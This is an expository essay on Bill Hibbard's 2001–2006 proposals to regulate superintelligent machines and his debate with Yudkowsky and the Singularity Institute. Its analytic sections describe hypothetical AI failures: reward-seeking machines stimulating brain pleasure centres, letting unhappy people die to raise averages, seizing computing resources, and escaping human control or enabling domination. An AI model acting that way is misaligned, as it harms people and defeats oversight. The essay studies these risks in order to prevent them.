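# Bill Hibbard's proposals to regulate the design of superintelligent machines

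## Bill Hibbard, the Singularity Institute and the debate of 2001 to 2006

Between 2001 and 2006 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that governments should regulate the design of superintelligent machines, which would be far more intelligent than any human. He wanted the law to require them to value human happiness, and he wanted public inspectors to examine the designs. His chief opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit that itself hoped to build a safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought that a machine built to Hibbard's specification would destroy the world, and that no law could prevent a disaster that nobody intended.

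The two men argued mostly by e-mail on public mailing lists, above all SL4, whose members discussed the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Hibbard collected many of the messages from both sides on his web pages at Wisconsin and linked them in order. His copies of two messages about democracy are extracts, with dots where he made cuts.

### Hibbard

Hibbard, born in 1948, earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's and doctorate in computer sciences, all at the University of Wisconsin. He worked at the university's Space Science and Engineering Center (SSEC), which studies the atmospheres of the Earth and other planets. There he was the principal author of Vis5D, Cave5D and VisAD, open-source programs that turn scientific data into pictures. These details come from MIRI's 2015 interview, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Vis5D shows weather simulations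 as 3D animations, and the Lifeboat Foundation ranks it as the leading program for that purpose in its profile *Dr. Bill Hibbard*.

Hibbard took a course in artificial intelligence in 1969, and in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) he recalled thinking ever since that machines much more intelligent than people would have a dramatic effect on humanity. In 1983 he bet that a computer would beat the world champion at Go by 2013, and lost. He later moved from visualization to a Machine Intelligence Project at the Center. On the project's page, which SSEC hosts, he wrote that its subjects were how to create machine intelligence and what that would do to society.

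When Hibbard (2003) drafted a rule in May 2003, he warned that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation, security or law enforcement, and that professionals would need to refine his ideas.

Despite the quarrel, Hibbard became a research associate of the Institute in December 2012, by which time it was called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That month he also recorded in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a dated list of his writings, that a paper of his had won the Institute's prize for the best safety paper at a conference on artificial general intelligence.

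### The Singularity Institute

The "singularity" in the Institute's name is an idea that Hibbard took from the writer Vernor Vinge. Hibbard (2005) explained it in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* as an explosive rise in intelligence that occurs when people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine designs a better one, and so on. The Institute wanted the machine that started this process to be a Friendly AI, its name for an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way.

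In 2001 the Institute released guidelines on Friendly AI to go with a much longer work by Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*. The Institute meant to build a Friendly AI itself. In October 2000 Brian Atkins (2000), writing as "we" for the Institute, had already told a worried correspondent that it had no plans to use evolutionary programming techniques. In June 2004 the Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004) passed on an announcement in which Yudkowsky described what a Friendly AI was supposed to do if the Singularity Institute "can get it running". He added, presumably as a joke, that if he heard no objections before the singularity he would assume the whole human species was content for him to go ahead.

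Yudkowsky's work was still at an early stage when the debate began. In his first reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2003) conceded that *Creating Friendly AI* was incomplete and that he did not yet have the full specification. One supporter on the list was still waiting for him to work out parts of the theory before anyone wrote code. In a message about the release of the guidelines, Yudkowsky said he was taking the actions that offered the best available chance of success, without necessarily predicting that they would succeed.

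Hibbard concluded that the Institute's plan depended on building AI before anyone else. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) found this hard to imagine, given competitors such as Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. The following May, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the Institute intended to implement AI first and take over the world before governments had time to react and, if not, who except a government would enforce its design. Yudkowsky was both a critic of Hibbard's rule and a prospective builder of AI, and the stricter version of the rule would have reserved such work for a government project.

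### Terms

Hibbard thought about minds in terms of *reinforcement learning*, which means learning by trying actions and favouring those that lead to reward. For example, a dog that gets a biscuit each time it sits will sit more often.

Hibbard used the term *reinforcement value* for whatever earns a learner its reward, and he treated this as the learner's basic motive. For shop staff paid on commission, the reinforcement value is sales, and paying them by customer ratings instead would soon change how they behave. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) describes reinforcement learning as simply a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them.

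Rewards often come late, so a learner has to work out which earlier action earned them. This is the problem of *credit assignment*. A chess player who wins on the fortieth move may have won the game on the twelfth, and will learn little from the victory without finding that out. To do so, the player needs some idea of what would have happened otherwise. Hibbard used the term *simulation model* for a mind's internal model of the world, which it uses to predict the distant effects of its actions. A tenant uses one when rehearsing a conversation with the landlord before knocking on the door. In a message of 11 May 2003, Hibbard (2003) equated reasoning with the simulation model and held that it had evolved to solve the credit assignment problem.

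His theory of mind also included a *discount rate*, which is how much less a learner values a reward because it comes later. Someone who would rather have ten dollars today than twelve next month has a high discount rate. Hibbard wanted machines to have rates that gave heavy weight to people's long-term satisfaction.

In *supervised learning*, a program learns from examples that people have already labelled. The result is often a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories, as an e-mail filter sorts messages into junk and not junk. Hibbard's 2001 proposal combined supervised learning with reinforcement learning. A program would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and its output would serve as the reward for a much more intelligent machine.

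The debaters also disagreed about how fast superintelligence would arrive. In a *soft takeoff*, it develops over years or decades, which gives society time to respond, as governments did to the car with driving tests and seat belts. A *hard takeoff* is too fast for such a response. Yudkowsky worried about a hard takeoff, in which a program rapidly improves itself, using each improvement to make the next. He wrote of AIs that "go FOOM". Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who took part in the discussion, thought speed was the most important difference between the two camps. He forecast a "semi-hard" takeoff. Hibbard (2003), answering Goertzel on 26 May, expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity.

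### The documents, 2001 to 2006

- February 2001: Hibbard published "Super-intelligent Machines", three pages in the periodical *Computer Graphics*. He later called it his first publication about intelligent machines and said that it defined his basic position. It condensed a book draft that he had put online, of which a version dated 7 April 2001 survives as *Götterdämmerung* (2001).
- 2002: Kluwer Academic/Plenum published the book, also called *Super-Intelligent Machines*. Its central point, as Hibbard told MIRI later, was the need for public education about, and public control over, AI above the human level. The publisher held the copyright and charged more than $100 a copy, so he could not hand out electronic copies.
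- 9 May 2003: Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, made four objections to the Institute's documents, beginning with its neglect of politics. He posted them to SL4 and to a second list, on artificial general intelligence, under the subject line "SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis". Yudkowsky replied within hours, and the argument ran for the rest of the month. Hibbard answered a long list of objections on 26 May. The same day Yudkowsky challenged him to name one enforceable regulation, and on 29 May he produced a draft.
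- October 2004: Hibbard's paper for a symposium of the AI society AAAI appeared, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004). In it he replaced the fixed recognition of happiness that he had proposed in 2001 with recognition that the machine would keep relearning.
- July 2005: Hibbard finished "The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines", an essay that set his proposal within a theory of the social contract. Hibbard (2005) also submitted a version to an AAAI symposium on machine ethics.
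- December 2005: Hibbard published a second critique of the Institute, this time of Collective Volition, Yudkowsky's newer theory, under which a powerful program would work out what humanity collectively wants. He thought it an improvement on the guidelines, though one that left several of his old objections unanswered.
- June 2006: Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was editing. The chapter quoted the 2001 article as an example of technical failure. Hibbard (2006) objected on 5 June, Yudkowsky answered the next day, and on 7 June Hibbard (2006) withdrew the part of the article in which he had proposed to hard-wire the recognition of emotions. He stood by reinforcement learning and by human happiness as the thing to reward.

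The chapter's use of the 2001 article needs a correction. Yudkowsky (2006) said on 6 June that he had singled out Hibbard from other researchers who made similar mistakes because Hibbard had published the idea in "a peer-reviewed AI journal". The chapter's editors wanted Yudkowsky to name the people he was arguing against. He thought it unfair to hold anyone to an e-mail written in half an hour, so he read the online version of Hibbard's book and then searched Hibbard's articles for a passage that made the same case.

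He found a magazine column. *Computer Graphics* was the periodical of SIGGRAPH, the computer-graphics group of the Association for Computing Machinery. Hibbard's opening sentence called the piece a column and said it was about machine intelligence "rather than visualization". He gave as his reason the popularity of a talk by the inventor Ray Kurzweil at the group's conference in 2000. The column had a standing title, VisFiles, under which Hibbard had published a list of the top ten visualization problems in 1999. At the end he addressed future superintelligent machines and told them that he would have liked to laugh at their jokes. Referees do not usually review that sort of writing, and there is no sign that they reviewed this column.

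Hibbard did not correct the description, and in his answer of 7 June he referred to "my 2001 paper". Despite the error, the quotation matches the printed text, and Yudkowsky had found the same ideas in the book. But a reader of Yudkowsky's explanation would mistake a short popular summary for a technical paper that specialists had vetted.

### Who spoke for the Institute

Yudkowsky signed his messages to Hibbard in both 2003 and 2006 as the Institute's Research Fellow, the title he had used when the guidelines came out. He also wrote the theory that Hibbard was attacking. By June 2006 he no longer stood by *Creating Friendly AI*, so a statement from 2001 is not reliable evidence of the Institute's position in 2006.

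People with no visible post at the Institute also defended its ideas on SL4. Durant Schoon (2003) wrote the longest such defence, on 14 May. He used an address at ilm.com, the domain of the film-effects company Industrial Light & Magic, and gave no Institute title. He said that he happened to agree with "Eliezer's view" and that he had not read Hibbard's book. Hibbard (2003) replied two days later, moving back and forth between Schoon's arguments and the faults of "the SIAI analysis" as though Schoon and the Institute were a single opponent.

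On 21 May, Samantha Atkins (2003), writing from an address at objectent.com, dismissed the idea of trusting the general public, saying that most of them believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. She shared a surname with Brian Atkins, who spoke for the Institute, but nothing in the exchange shows that she worked there. Hibbard nevertheless cited her message, along with one of Yudkowsky's, in a note at the foot of his first critique as evidence of the Institute's contempt for ordinary people.

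Yudkowsky also criticised democracy harshly. In the extract of 29 May that Hibbard kept, Yudkowsky (2003) complained that Congress could not understand how little it knew, but it was Atkins, not Yudkowsky, who called the voters ignorant. Hibbard could distinguish the SIAI from the list's members when he chose, as he did on 26 May when he attributed the case for unregulated AI to "the SIAI and most members of the SL4 mailing list".

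## Hibbard's first claim: superintelligent machines should be built to value human happiness

### Motives instead of rules

Hibbard offered his design as an alternative to the three laws of robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for a 1942 science-fiction story. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

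In 2001 Hibbard objected that all laws are ambiguous and take judgement to apply. Suppose a robot with Asimov's laws looks after a man who smokes. Smoking will harm him, so the first law seems to require the robot to take away his cigarettes, even if he orders it not to. But "harm" might cover only harm that he has not chosen. A sensible human judge could settle this, but Hibbard was worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

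The following year, in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, Hibbard asked who the judges would be. He argued that machines judging their own cases would provide no safeguard, and that the complexity of the cases would overwhelm human judges. He compared the laws to an expert system, a program that follows a fixed set of rules. He thought such programs could not produce intelligent behaviour because the world is too complex for any fixed set of rules to describe, and that laws for machines would fail for the same reason.

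People acquire judgement by learning, and Hibbard held that what they learn depends on what they find rewarding. He therefore wanted to choose the rewards of superintelligent machines. In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard (2008) responded to Kurzweil's warning that a greater intelligence will always find a way around the precautions of a lesser one. He proposed designing machines that would have no motive to evade those precautions.

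"Happiness" is almost as vague as "harm", so building machines to value it doesn't remove the ambiguity. But lawmakers have to word a law in advance, whereas a machine can learn what a word means from thousands of examples, as children learn most words without hearing a definition. The proposal depends on how well the machine learns that meaning.

On 15 June 2006 Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he had picked reinforcement learning as his model partly because it offered this alternative to Asimov. He also liked it because it was open-ended, and there was much he did not know about how brains work. He used the term for a type of problem that many different algorithms might solve. His examples included evolution, where survival rewards a mutation, and science, where a successful prediction rewards a theory. Defining it this way let him say what a superintelligent machine should value decades before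 anyone knew how to build one, though it also meant that nobody could test the design.

### The design of 2001

The design in the 2001 column has three steps:

1. People build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language.
2. Engineers hard-wire what those machines have learned into much more intelligent machines, as their innate emotions. Human happiness then reinforces the intelligent machine's behaviour and human unhappiness discourages it.
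3. The intelligent machine learns to predict how happy people will be in future, and its predictions serve as rewards too.

Without the third step, the machine would respond only to people's immediate expressions. As a dentist, it would never drill a tooth, because every wince would count against it, but it would drill if it predicted the patient's happiness over the next ten years. Hibbard compared this kind of prediction to the learning programs that investors already used to forecast prices. He also suggested training the machine to predict health, wealth and other measures of the quality of life, and rewarding it for those as well.

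Hibbard chose happiness because he trusted people to know what was good for them. In 2002 he likened this to democracy, which treats people as the best judges of their own interests. In 2005 he considered using a complex formula for well-being instead, but decided that letting people express their well-being through their own happiness gave them more freedom. For example, a machine with a formula that gave points for health might pour away an old man's wine, even if he would rather have the wine than another year of life.

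Hibbard wanted the machine to love people as a mother loves her children, valuing each of them and putting her energy where they need it. In 2001 he warned against reducing this to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He did not want to copy every part of a mother's love, because a mother wants to be with her children and people might prefer a machine to leave them alone. He suggested rewarding the machine when people wanted its company, so that it would try to be good company without forcing itself on anyone.

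Hibbard also thought it very dangerous to give the machine any values in its own interest, because people would not understand its thoughts well enough to sort out a conflict between its interests and theirs. In 2002 he allowed for interests that the machine would work out for itself, such as an interest in predicting more accurately so as to serve people better. He called these interests safe because they derive from human interests and so remain subordinate to them. He gave no further argument for this, and three years later he added a rule to restrain the machine's interest in predicting more accurately.

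Hibbard thought that if machines could not pursue their own happiness, people should take responsibility for it. He hoped this would be easy. The Dalai Lama teaches that compassion and lack of ego lead to happiness, so a machine with both might be happy anyway.

The same article extends the requirement to people who move their minds into machines. Hibbard expected most people to want this eventually, for longer life and greater intelligence, but he thought humans too selfish to hold such power safely. They would have to accept innate love for everyone as a condition. They would bring their selfish emotions with them, but the constant pressure of this love would gradually train those emotions away.

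### The theory of mind behind the design

By 2005 Hibbard was describing a mind as a set of interacting learning processes, each with five parts. The first is a reinforcement value, which for a cook is the pleasure of the people she feeds. The second is her inputs, which are the taste and smell of the food and the look on the diners' faces. The third is her outputs, which are chopping, stirring and heating. The fourth is her way of learning, which includes a simulation model that lets her predict that soup left simmering for an hour will taste saltier. The fifth is her discount rate, and a low rate makes her care whether tonight's guests come back next month.

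The brain depends heavily on its simulation model, because it learns easily only from rewards that follow quickly and predictably. In 2002 Hibbard pointed out that a person can imagine an action and its result within seconds of each other, and learn from the imagined sequence as if it had happened. He thought consciousness had evolved for this purpose.

In an artificial mind, some processes would learn a predictive model and others would use it. Hibbard proposed in 2004 that the learning processes should be rewarded only for accurate prediction, and that human happiness should be the only value reinforcing the machine's behaviour in the outside world. He thought this one value would be enough to make the machine learn language and manners, because it would want to please its human teachers.

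His theory also led him to think that safety should depend mainly on the machine's values. On 11 May 2003 Hibbard objected that the Singularity Institute's guidelines meant "controlling the AI's thoughts". He wanted designers to make the machine's learning and reasoning accurate and otherwise leave them alone, except through its education. He thought its teachers should be well-adjusted people, under public monitoring and screened like those who control major weapons.

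Hibbard argued that even a reward as simple as smiles could lead a machine to develop something like love. Writing on Mother's Day, he compared the machine to a baby, whose love for its mother begins with the simple pleasures of touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As the baby learns, it builds a model of its mother and her surroundings, and the simple pleasures become connected to a rich set of values about her. Hibbard expected a machine to start in the same way with simple measures of human happiness, then develop a model of what makes people happy in the long run and acquire many further values about people in general and about particular people. Because these values would all grow out of human happiness, they could change as human values changed.

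Hibbard compared the machine to a mother in 2001 and later to a baby. The first comparison shows how the machine should treat people, and the second shows how it might come to do so from a simple start. But hunger, fear and self-interest also help to form a baby into an adult, and Hibbard wanted to leave these out of the machine. The baby analogy makes it plausible that simple rewards can develop into complex attachments, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so in a mind with only one kind of reward for its behaviour towards others.

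A machine that valued happiness but discounted the future too heavily would give people immediate pleasures and ignore the later harm.

Illustration 1: a drug. Suppose that a drug gives someone 10 points of happiness now and costs them 2 points a year for the next 20 years. A yearly discount factor is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each year of delay, so an impatient machine has a low one. With a factor *d*, the machine values the drug at

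10 − 2(*d* + *d*² + … + *d*²⁰).

At a factor of 0.5, next year's 2 points count as 1 and the following year's as 0.5. The 20 years of misery come to about 2 points and the total is about +8, so the machine supplies the drug. At 0.95, later years count for much more. The misery comes to about 24 points and the total is about −14, so the machine withholds the drug. The decision changes at a factor of about 0.84. The two machines decide differently even though both value human happiness and predict the drug's effects perfectly. In 2004 Hibbard therefore asked for heavy weighting of the long term, which would also push the machine to study what makes people happy in the long run.

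### Relearning who is human and who is happy

Hibbard gave up fixed recognition in 2004 because the world would change, especially under the influence of intelligent machines. The following year he added that technology would bring new ways to modify people, through biology or prosthetics. A machine with a fixed idea of a human face might not recognise its owner's grandchildren if they had been modified.

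His new design has two sets of learning processes. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises as human agree with it. The second learns how to behave, and is rewarded for the happiness of those people, as recognised by the first set.

If an accident left a woman with an artificial face that glowed green when she was pleased, a machine of the 2001 type would find no smile and might not even count her as a person. Under the 2004 design, her friends, who already count as human, would disagree with the machine, and it would learn from them that she is human too and that green means happy. From then on, her own agreement would also count. Hibbard thought that people do much the same, since they care about other people's expressions and keep learning how to read them.

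However, the woman depends on her friends, because the people whom the machine already recognises decide who else it will recognise. A group that it overlooked at the start could be added only if those people agreed. Hibbard did not say in the 2004 paper who would choose the people it recognised first.

Hibbard withdrew the hard-wired design on 7 June 2006, though he was not sure that fixed recognition must end badly. The machine might infer that people would be happier if they could change their physical form and still count as human, and might then modify itself to allow this. But he reasoned that if he was hoping for that, he might as well design the relearning in from the beginning. On 15 June he said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 article. He claimed only that his newer ideas were "more likely" to produce a friendly machine, because he did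 not believe anyone could prove that a machine would stay friendly for ever.

In the same message, Hibbard changed the standard the machine had to meet. He had asked for a machine that recognised humans and their emotions as accurately as any human, but he agreed that Yudkowsky's suggested wording, "classify in the same way humans do", was better. Accuracy implies a correct answer in the data, whereas the new wording makes human consensus the test. Hibbard also relied on relearning when critics said his machine would fill the world with smiling dolls. According to his own list of writings, he published a note called *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* in September 2012.

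### Pleasure and a satisfying life

Even a machine with the lowest discount rate would supply a drug that gave permanent pleasure and never had bad effects. In 2005 Hibbard addressed this by having the machine look for people's expression of long-term satisfaction with their lives instead of pleasure. He cited the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's paradox of hedonism, that people who strive for immediate pleasure do not find happiness, while those with some purpose outside their own pleasure do.

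Robin Lee Powell, another member of SL4, objected in June 2006 that the machine would find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. When Hibbard referred him to the 2005 essay, Powell answered that leaving them on *was* long-term life satisfaction, and that the machine could just as well switch on the "satisfaction centers". He added that he cared about what people said they wanted, while the machine would care only about making them happy.

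Hibbard replied on 8 June that most people would not recognise such a life as satisfying. They look for physical and social activity, love, meaningful work and curious conversation, and a machine that had learned from them would look for the same things. It would also consider what people say they want, because people express their emotions partly through what they say and how they live.

This idea of happiness is much broader than a smile, and includes people's stated wishes and their considered opinion of what makes a good life. It gives Hibbard a reasonable answer to Powell, but it also makes happiness much harder to recognise than the 2001 column suggested. Simple machines might learn to recognise a smile, but a machine would need to understand a great deal about human life to recognise meaningful work.

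Hibbard expected superintelligent machines to understand human happiness. He often used an estimate that a person can know about 200 others well, and he thought that machines would eventually know billions. In the list of conditions that he sent to Yudkowsky on 7 June 2006, the machine models every human being, what produces long-term happiness in each, and how people's dealings with one another affect their happiness.

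### Adding up different people's happiness

A machine that serves everyone has to choose between people, so it needs a way to combine their happiness into one reward. Hibbard returned to this problem several times between 2004 and 2006.

In Illustration 2, Ann, Ben and Cara have made-up happiness scores of 8, 6 and −4, on a scale from −10 to +10. The machine can do one of four things. For simplicity, Ann and Ben do not grieve if Cara dies.

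| What the machine does | Scores afterwards | Sum | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases Ann and Ben | 10, 9, −4 | 15 | 5.0 | −4 |
| Helps Cara, at some cost to the others | 6, 5, 2 | 13 | 4.3 | 2 |
| Creates three more people, at some cost to Ann and Ben | 7, 5, −4, 3, 3, 3 | 17 | 2.8 | −4 |
| Lets Cara die, and leaves her out of the count | 8, 6 | 14 | 7.0 | 6 |
| Lets Cara die, and counts her at −10 | 8, 6, −10 | 4 | 1.3 | −10 |

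If the machine doesn't count the dead, it would let Cara die under two of the three rules. Hibbard saw this danger in averages in 2001, and the table shows that a rule favouring the worst-off has it too, because Cara's death removes the lowest score. From 2004 he proposed that the machine keep counting people after they die, at the greatest possible unhappiness. Letting Cara die then becomes the worst choice in every column.

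When the dead are included, the three rules require different behaviour from a machine. A machine that maximises the sum of happiness creates more people, even though nobody already alive gains from it. Hibbard wanted to remove this incentive, and on 7 June 2006 he asked for some method, "such as by averaging", that would not reward simply increasing or decreasing the number of people. He had rejected averages five years earlier, but the rule about the dead had since resolved his objection.

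A machine that maximises the average ignores Cara and pleases the two people who are already doing well. Hibbard wanted to prevent this by giving priority to the unhappy. In 2004 and 2006 he proposed weighting unhappiness more heavily than happiness. In the table, if each point below zero counts double, helping Cara gives the highest average. In 2005 he went further and said that machines should try to maximise the happiness of the least happy people. He took this from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who did not know their own position in society would want wealth distributed to benefit the worst-off. Hibbard thought this was a good principle for machines because nobody knows what life will be like after the singularity. He also expected it to protect minorities from majorities that wanted to oppress them.

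Hibbard himself noticed a problem with the stricter version. Suppose Cara has an illness that keeps her at −4 whatever anyone does. Every choice that leaves her alive then scores −4, so the machine has no reason to do anything for Ann or Ben. Hibbard said only that this should be avoided, and hoped that a superintelligence would be able to help with any unhappiness.

Hibbard's rule about the dead makes matters worse. After a single death, the lowest score is −10 whatever the machine does, so the machine can't distinguish good choices from bad ones unless it also compares the next-worst-off people. An average with extra weight for unhappiness works better, because the death lowers the score of every choice and the differences among the living still count. Hibbard returned to this extra weighting in his 2008 article, but did not give either difficulty as a reason.

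In 2005 Hibbard also proposed a rule for when a machine could add computing power. A machine rewarded for accurate prediction has a reason to acquire more computers, and might take electricity or materials that people need. Under the rule, it should expand only when its simulation model predicted that the extra accuracy would produce a net gain in human happiness. This would prevent a machine from knowingly impoverishing people to improve its predictions. It would help less if the machine mispredicted the effects of expanding, because that prediction comes from the same model it is trying to improve.

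Some of these rules also involve disputed moral choices. If the machine scores death as the greatest possible unhappiness, it could never help a patient in constant pain who asks to die. Hibbard acknowledged that euthanasia and the distribution of wealth were matters of political debate, and concluded that a political process would have to settle what the machines should value.

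## Hibbard's second claim: only public pressure and law can make the owners of such machines comply

### The argument from owners' interests

*Creating Friendly AI* had relied on the people who would build superintelligent machines. The most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, and those researchers would be the most likely to handle the problem of safety. In his critique of 9 May 2003, Hibbard replied that history teaches the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. He also thought that researchers would not be the ones who chose the machines' values. His argument runs as follows:

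1. The most powerful machines will run on computers that cost billions of dollars, which only corporations and governments can afford.
2. The owners will give these machines their own values. Corporations will choose profit, and governments will choose political and military power.
3. Researchers who want to serve humanity cannot prevent this, because the owners will get hold of their ideas.
4. The public usually protects itself against powerful interests through political movements and elected government.
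5. So only a strong public movement, acting through elected government, can make the owners build machines that protect everyone.

Hibbard contrasted the $5,000 computer on a researcher's desk with the $5,000,000,000 computer of a wealthy organization. He thought the dangerous machines would be ones that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people, and that no individual could afford to run one. He expected that researchers would publish their breakthroughs, sell them or make them while working for a wealthy organization, or that a government would seize them. If a researcher published a learning algorithm hoping that hospitals would use it, an investment bank could use it too, and her hopes wouldn't affect what the bank's machine valued. Two days later Hibbard warned that machines built to maximise profit might empower their owners at everyone else's expense, and that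 machines built for military victory might kill a lot of people.

Researchers have some power, since they can refuse to work. Hibbard discussed this in April 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director. Muehlhauser thought that persuading a few key scientists to stop might delay the crucial insights by years or decades. He gave the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. But the project built the bomb without Rotblat, so the example fits Hibbard's argument at least as well as Muehlhauser's.

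Hibbard's forecast of who would own the computers was about right for corporations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In Epoch AI's data, which do not cover every owner, Google had the most capacity and the next three largest owners were also companies.

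The company that owns the computers is often not the one that trains the machine. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing capacity from cloud companies, and estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Use differs enough from ownership that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced separate estimates for it. Hibbard treated the owner and the developer as one organization. His argument still holds, because both are wealthy and have interests of their own, but a law would need to specify which of them had to comply.

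### The Davida case

In December 2005 Hibbard argued that even if the Singularity Institute built the first true AI, the US government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or publicised their work. He claimed that "this is exactly what happened" to George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, after Davida applied to patent an encryption device in 1977. Hibbard said Davida's work threatened the government's ability to break foreign codes.

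According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the university filed the patent application through an affiliated foundation in October 1977. Six months later the Patent and Trademark Office told Davida that he would face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents. The Office gave no justification, no end date and no indication of how to appeal. After widely reported protests, it rescinded the order in June 1978.

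There is no sign that the government took over Davida's work. That July the patent lawyer Howard Bremer (1978) sent a colleague a copy of a secrecy order on an application connected with the same university. The copy does not name the inventor, but the circumstances fit Davida's case. A notice on the form warns the recipient not to infer that the government has adopted the invention or is considering it.

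The order may also have been a mistake. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980), in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, quoted Admiral Inman, then director of the National Security Agency (NSA), calling it "a bureaucratic error". Middle managers had requested it even though the material was already public. After the publicity, a higher-level committee reviewed the order and found it unwarranted.

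The same report describes an example that better supports Hibbard's claim. A group of inventors led by Carl Nicolai applied to patent a device that scrambled voices on the radio. Reviewers at the NSA disagreed about whether to keep it secret, and Inman personally chose secrecy because he thought the agency should err on the side of national security. The government lifted that order too, in October 1978, but the Committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

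These cases support Hibbard's claim that a government can silence a researcher, though not his claim that it would take over the research. They also support his faith in public pressure, because protest got Davida's order lifted within weeks. But they raise a difficulty for his plan, which relied on the government to restrain owners even though it was an owner itself. In 2005 he described the Department of Defense as the largest funder of AI research. An agency that inspected machines would therefore need the power to refuse the military, and Hibbard relied on voters to make it use that power.

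### The argument from equality

By July 2005 Hibbard had another reason for wanting the public to choose the machines' values, which he took from the idea of a social contract. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes described this contract as a bargain that self-interested people make to live in peace, and his version gave rulers and subjects different rights. Hibbard thought the contract had been moving towards equality ever since, and pointed to the end of slavery in most places, the replacement of monarchies by democracies, and the spread of public education and welfare.

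Hibbard thought this trend had two causes in human nature. One was that people are roughly equal in intelligence. He pointed out that computers could already match the skills that distinguished the chess champion Garry Kasparov from other people, but were far from matching the skills Kasparov shared with everyone. The other cause was that people have evolved social feelings and a sense of obligation. Hibbard cited experiments in which most people could solve a logic puzzle only when its wording concerned a social obligation.

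A superintelligent machine would end the rough equality of intelligence. Hibbard illustrated this with the fact that a person can know only about 200 people well, a figure he took from M. Bownds's book *Biology of Mind* (1999). A party organiser who knows 200 voters has to guess from opinion polls what the rest want. A machine could know every voter, and Hibbard feared that it would have great power to predict and manipulate politics and the economy.

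Machines would also make the powerful less dependent on ordinary people. Hibbard expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people, causing 100% unemployment. Intelligent weapons would let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. A government that needed neither workers nor soldiers would have less reason to keep its side of the bargain.

People have had to accept human nature as evolution made it, but they can design the nature of machines. Hibbard expected machines to be the main power in society, so their values would largely define the new social contract. A company that chose those values would in effect be writing the contract for everyone else.

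The historical part of this argument is incomplete. People were presumably about as equal in intelligence under slavery and absolute monarchy as they are now, so equal intelligence is not enough to produce equal rights. Hibbard needs only the weaker claim that equal rights would not last without equal intelligence. He could not test this on any human society, since none has had members far more intelligent than the rest. His closest comparison was between species, where he argued that humans rule the world because of their intelligence.

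### Ban, no regulation or regulation

On 26 May 2003 Hibbard set out three policies. Governments could prohibit AI, allow it without regulation, or allow it and regulate it.

The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in *Wired* magazine in April 2000 that society should give up intelligent robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules). Hibbard thought a ban politically unlikely, because people would want the benefits and politicians would struggle to decide when to stop a technology that kept creating wealth and freeing people from work. He also thought a ban technically impossible, because advancing technology would make it easier to build an outlaw machine in secret, and nobody was going to stop technological progress worldwide. In 2005 he added that regulated superintelligent machines would be good at detecting outlaw technology, so developing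 them was safer than waiting for an outlaw to surprise everyone.

Hibbard's own comparison with nuclear energy weakens the political part of this case. On 11 May 2003 he wrote that Americans had decided democratically to stop building nuclear power plants because they were worried about safety. A frightened public can evidently give up a useful technology. AI might still be harder to give up, since a country without nuclear plants can burn coal or gas, but there may be no substitute for a machine that can do every job.

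Hibbard rejected the second policy, no regulation, partly because he thought the public would never accept it. Films and books had prepared people to fear AI, he argued, and people would demand action once machines began to surprise them, if there was time. He also put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0", because wealthy institutions would have motives to build unsafe machines and even well-meaning ones might compromise safety for mildly selfish reasons.

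He did not calculate this figure, and how plausible it is depends on what "unsafe" means. If an unsafe machine is one that serves its owners at other people's expense, the owners' interests are a good reason to expect one. They are a much weaker reason to expect a machine that kills everyone, because the owners would die too. In 2012 Hibbard distinguished the technical risk, that AI would escape all human control, from the political risk, that a small group would use AI to dominate everyone else. He worried more about the political risk.

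A reader who commented on the Muehlhauser and Hibbard dialogue thought even this unlikely. The reader argued that a project meant to benefit everyone would attract money and support more easily, while people would abandon one that seemed unfair. The reader also thought that even if a small club did get its own machine, its members would care a little about everyone else. If the machine spent only 0.001% of its resources on the rest of humanity, the reader thought, that would still be far better than extinction.

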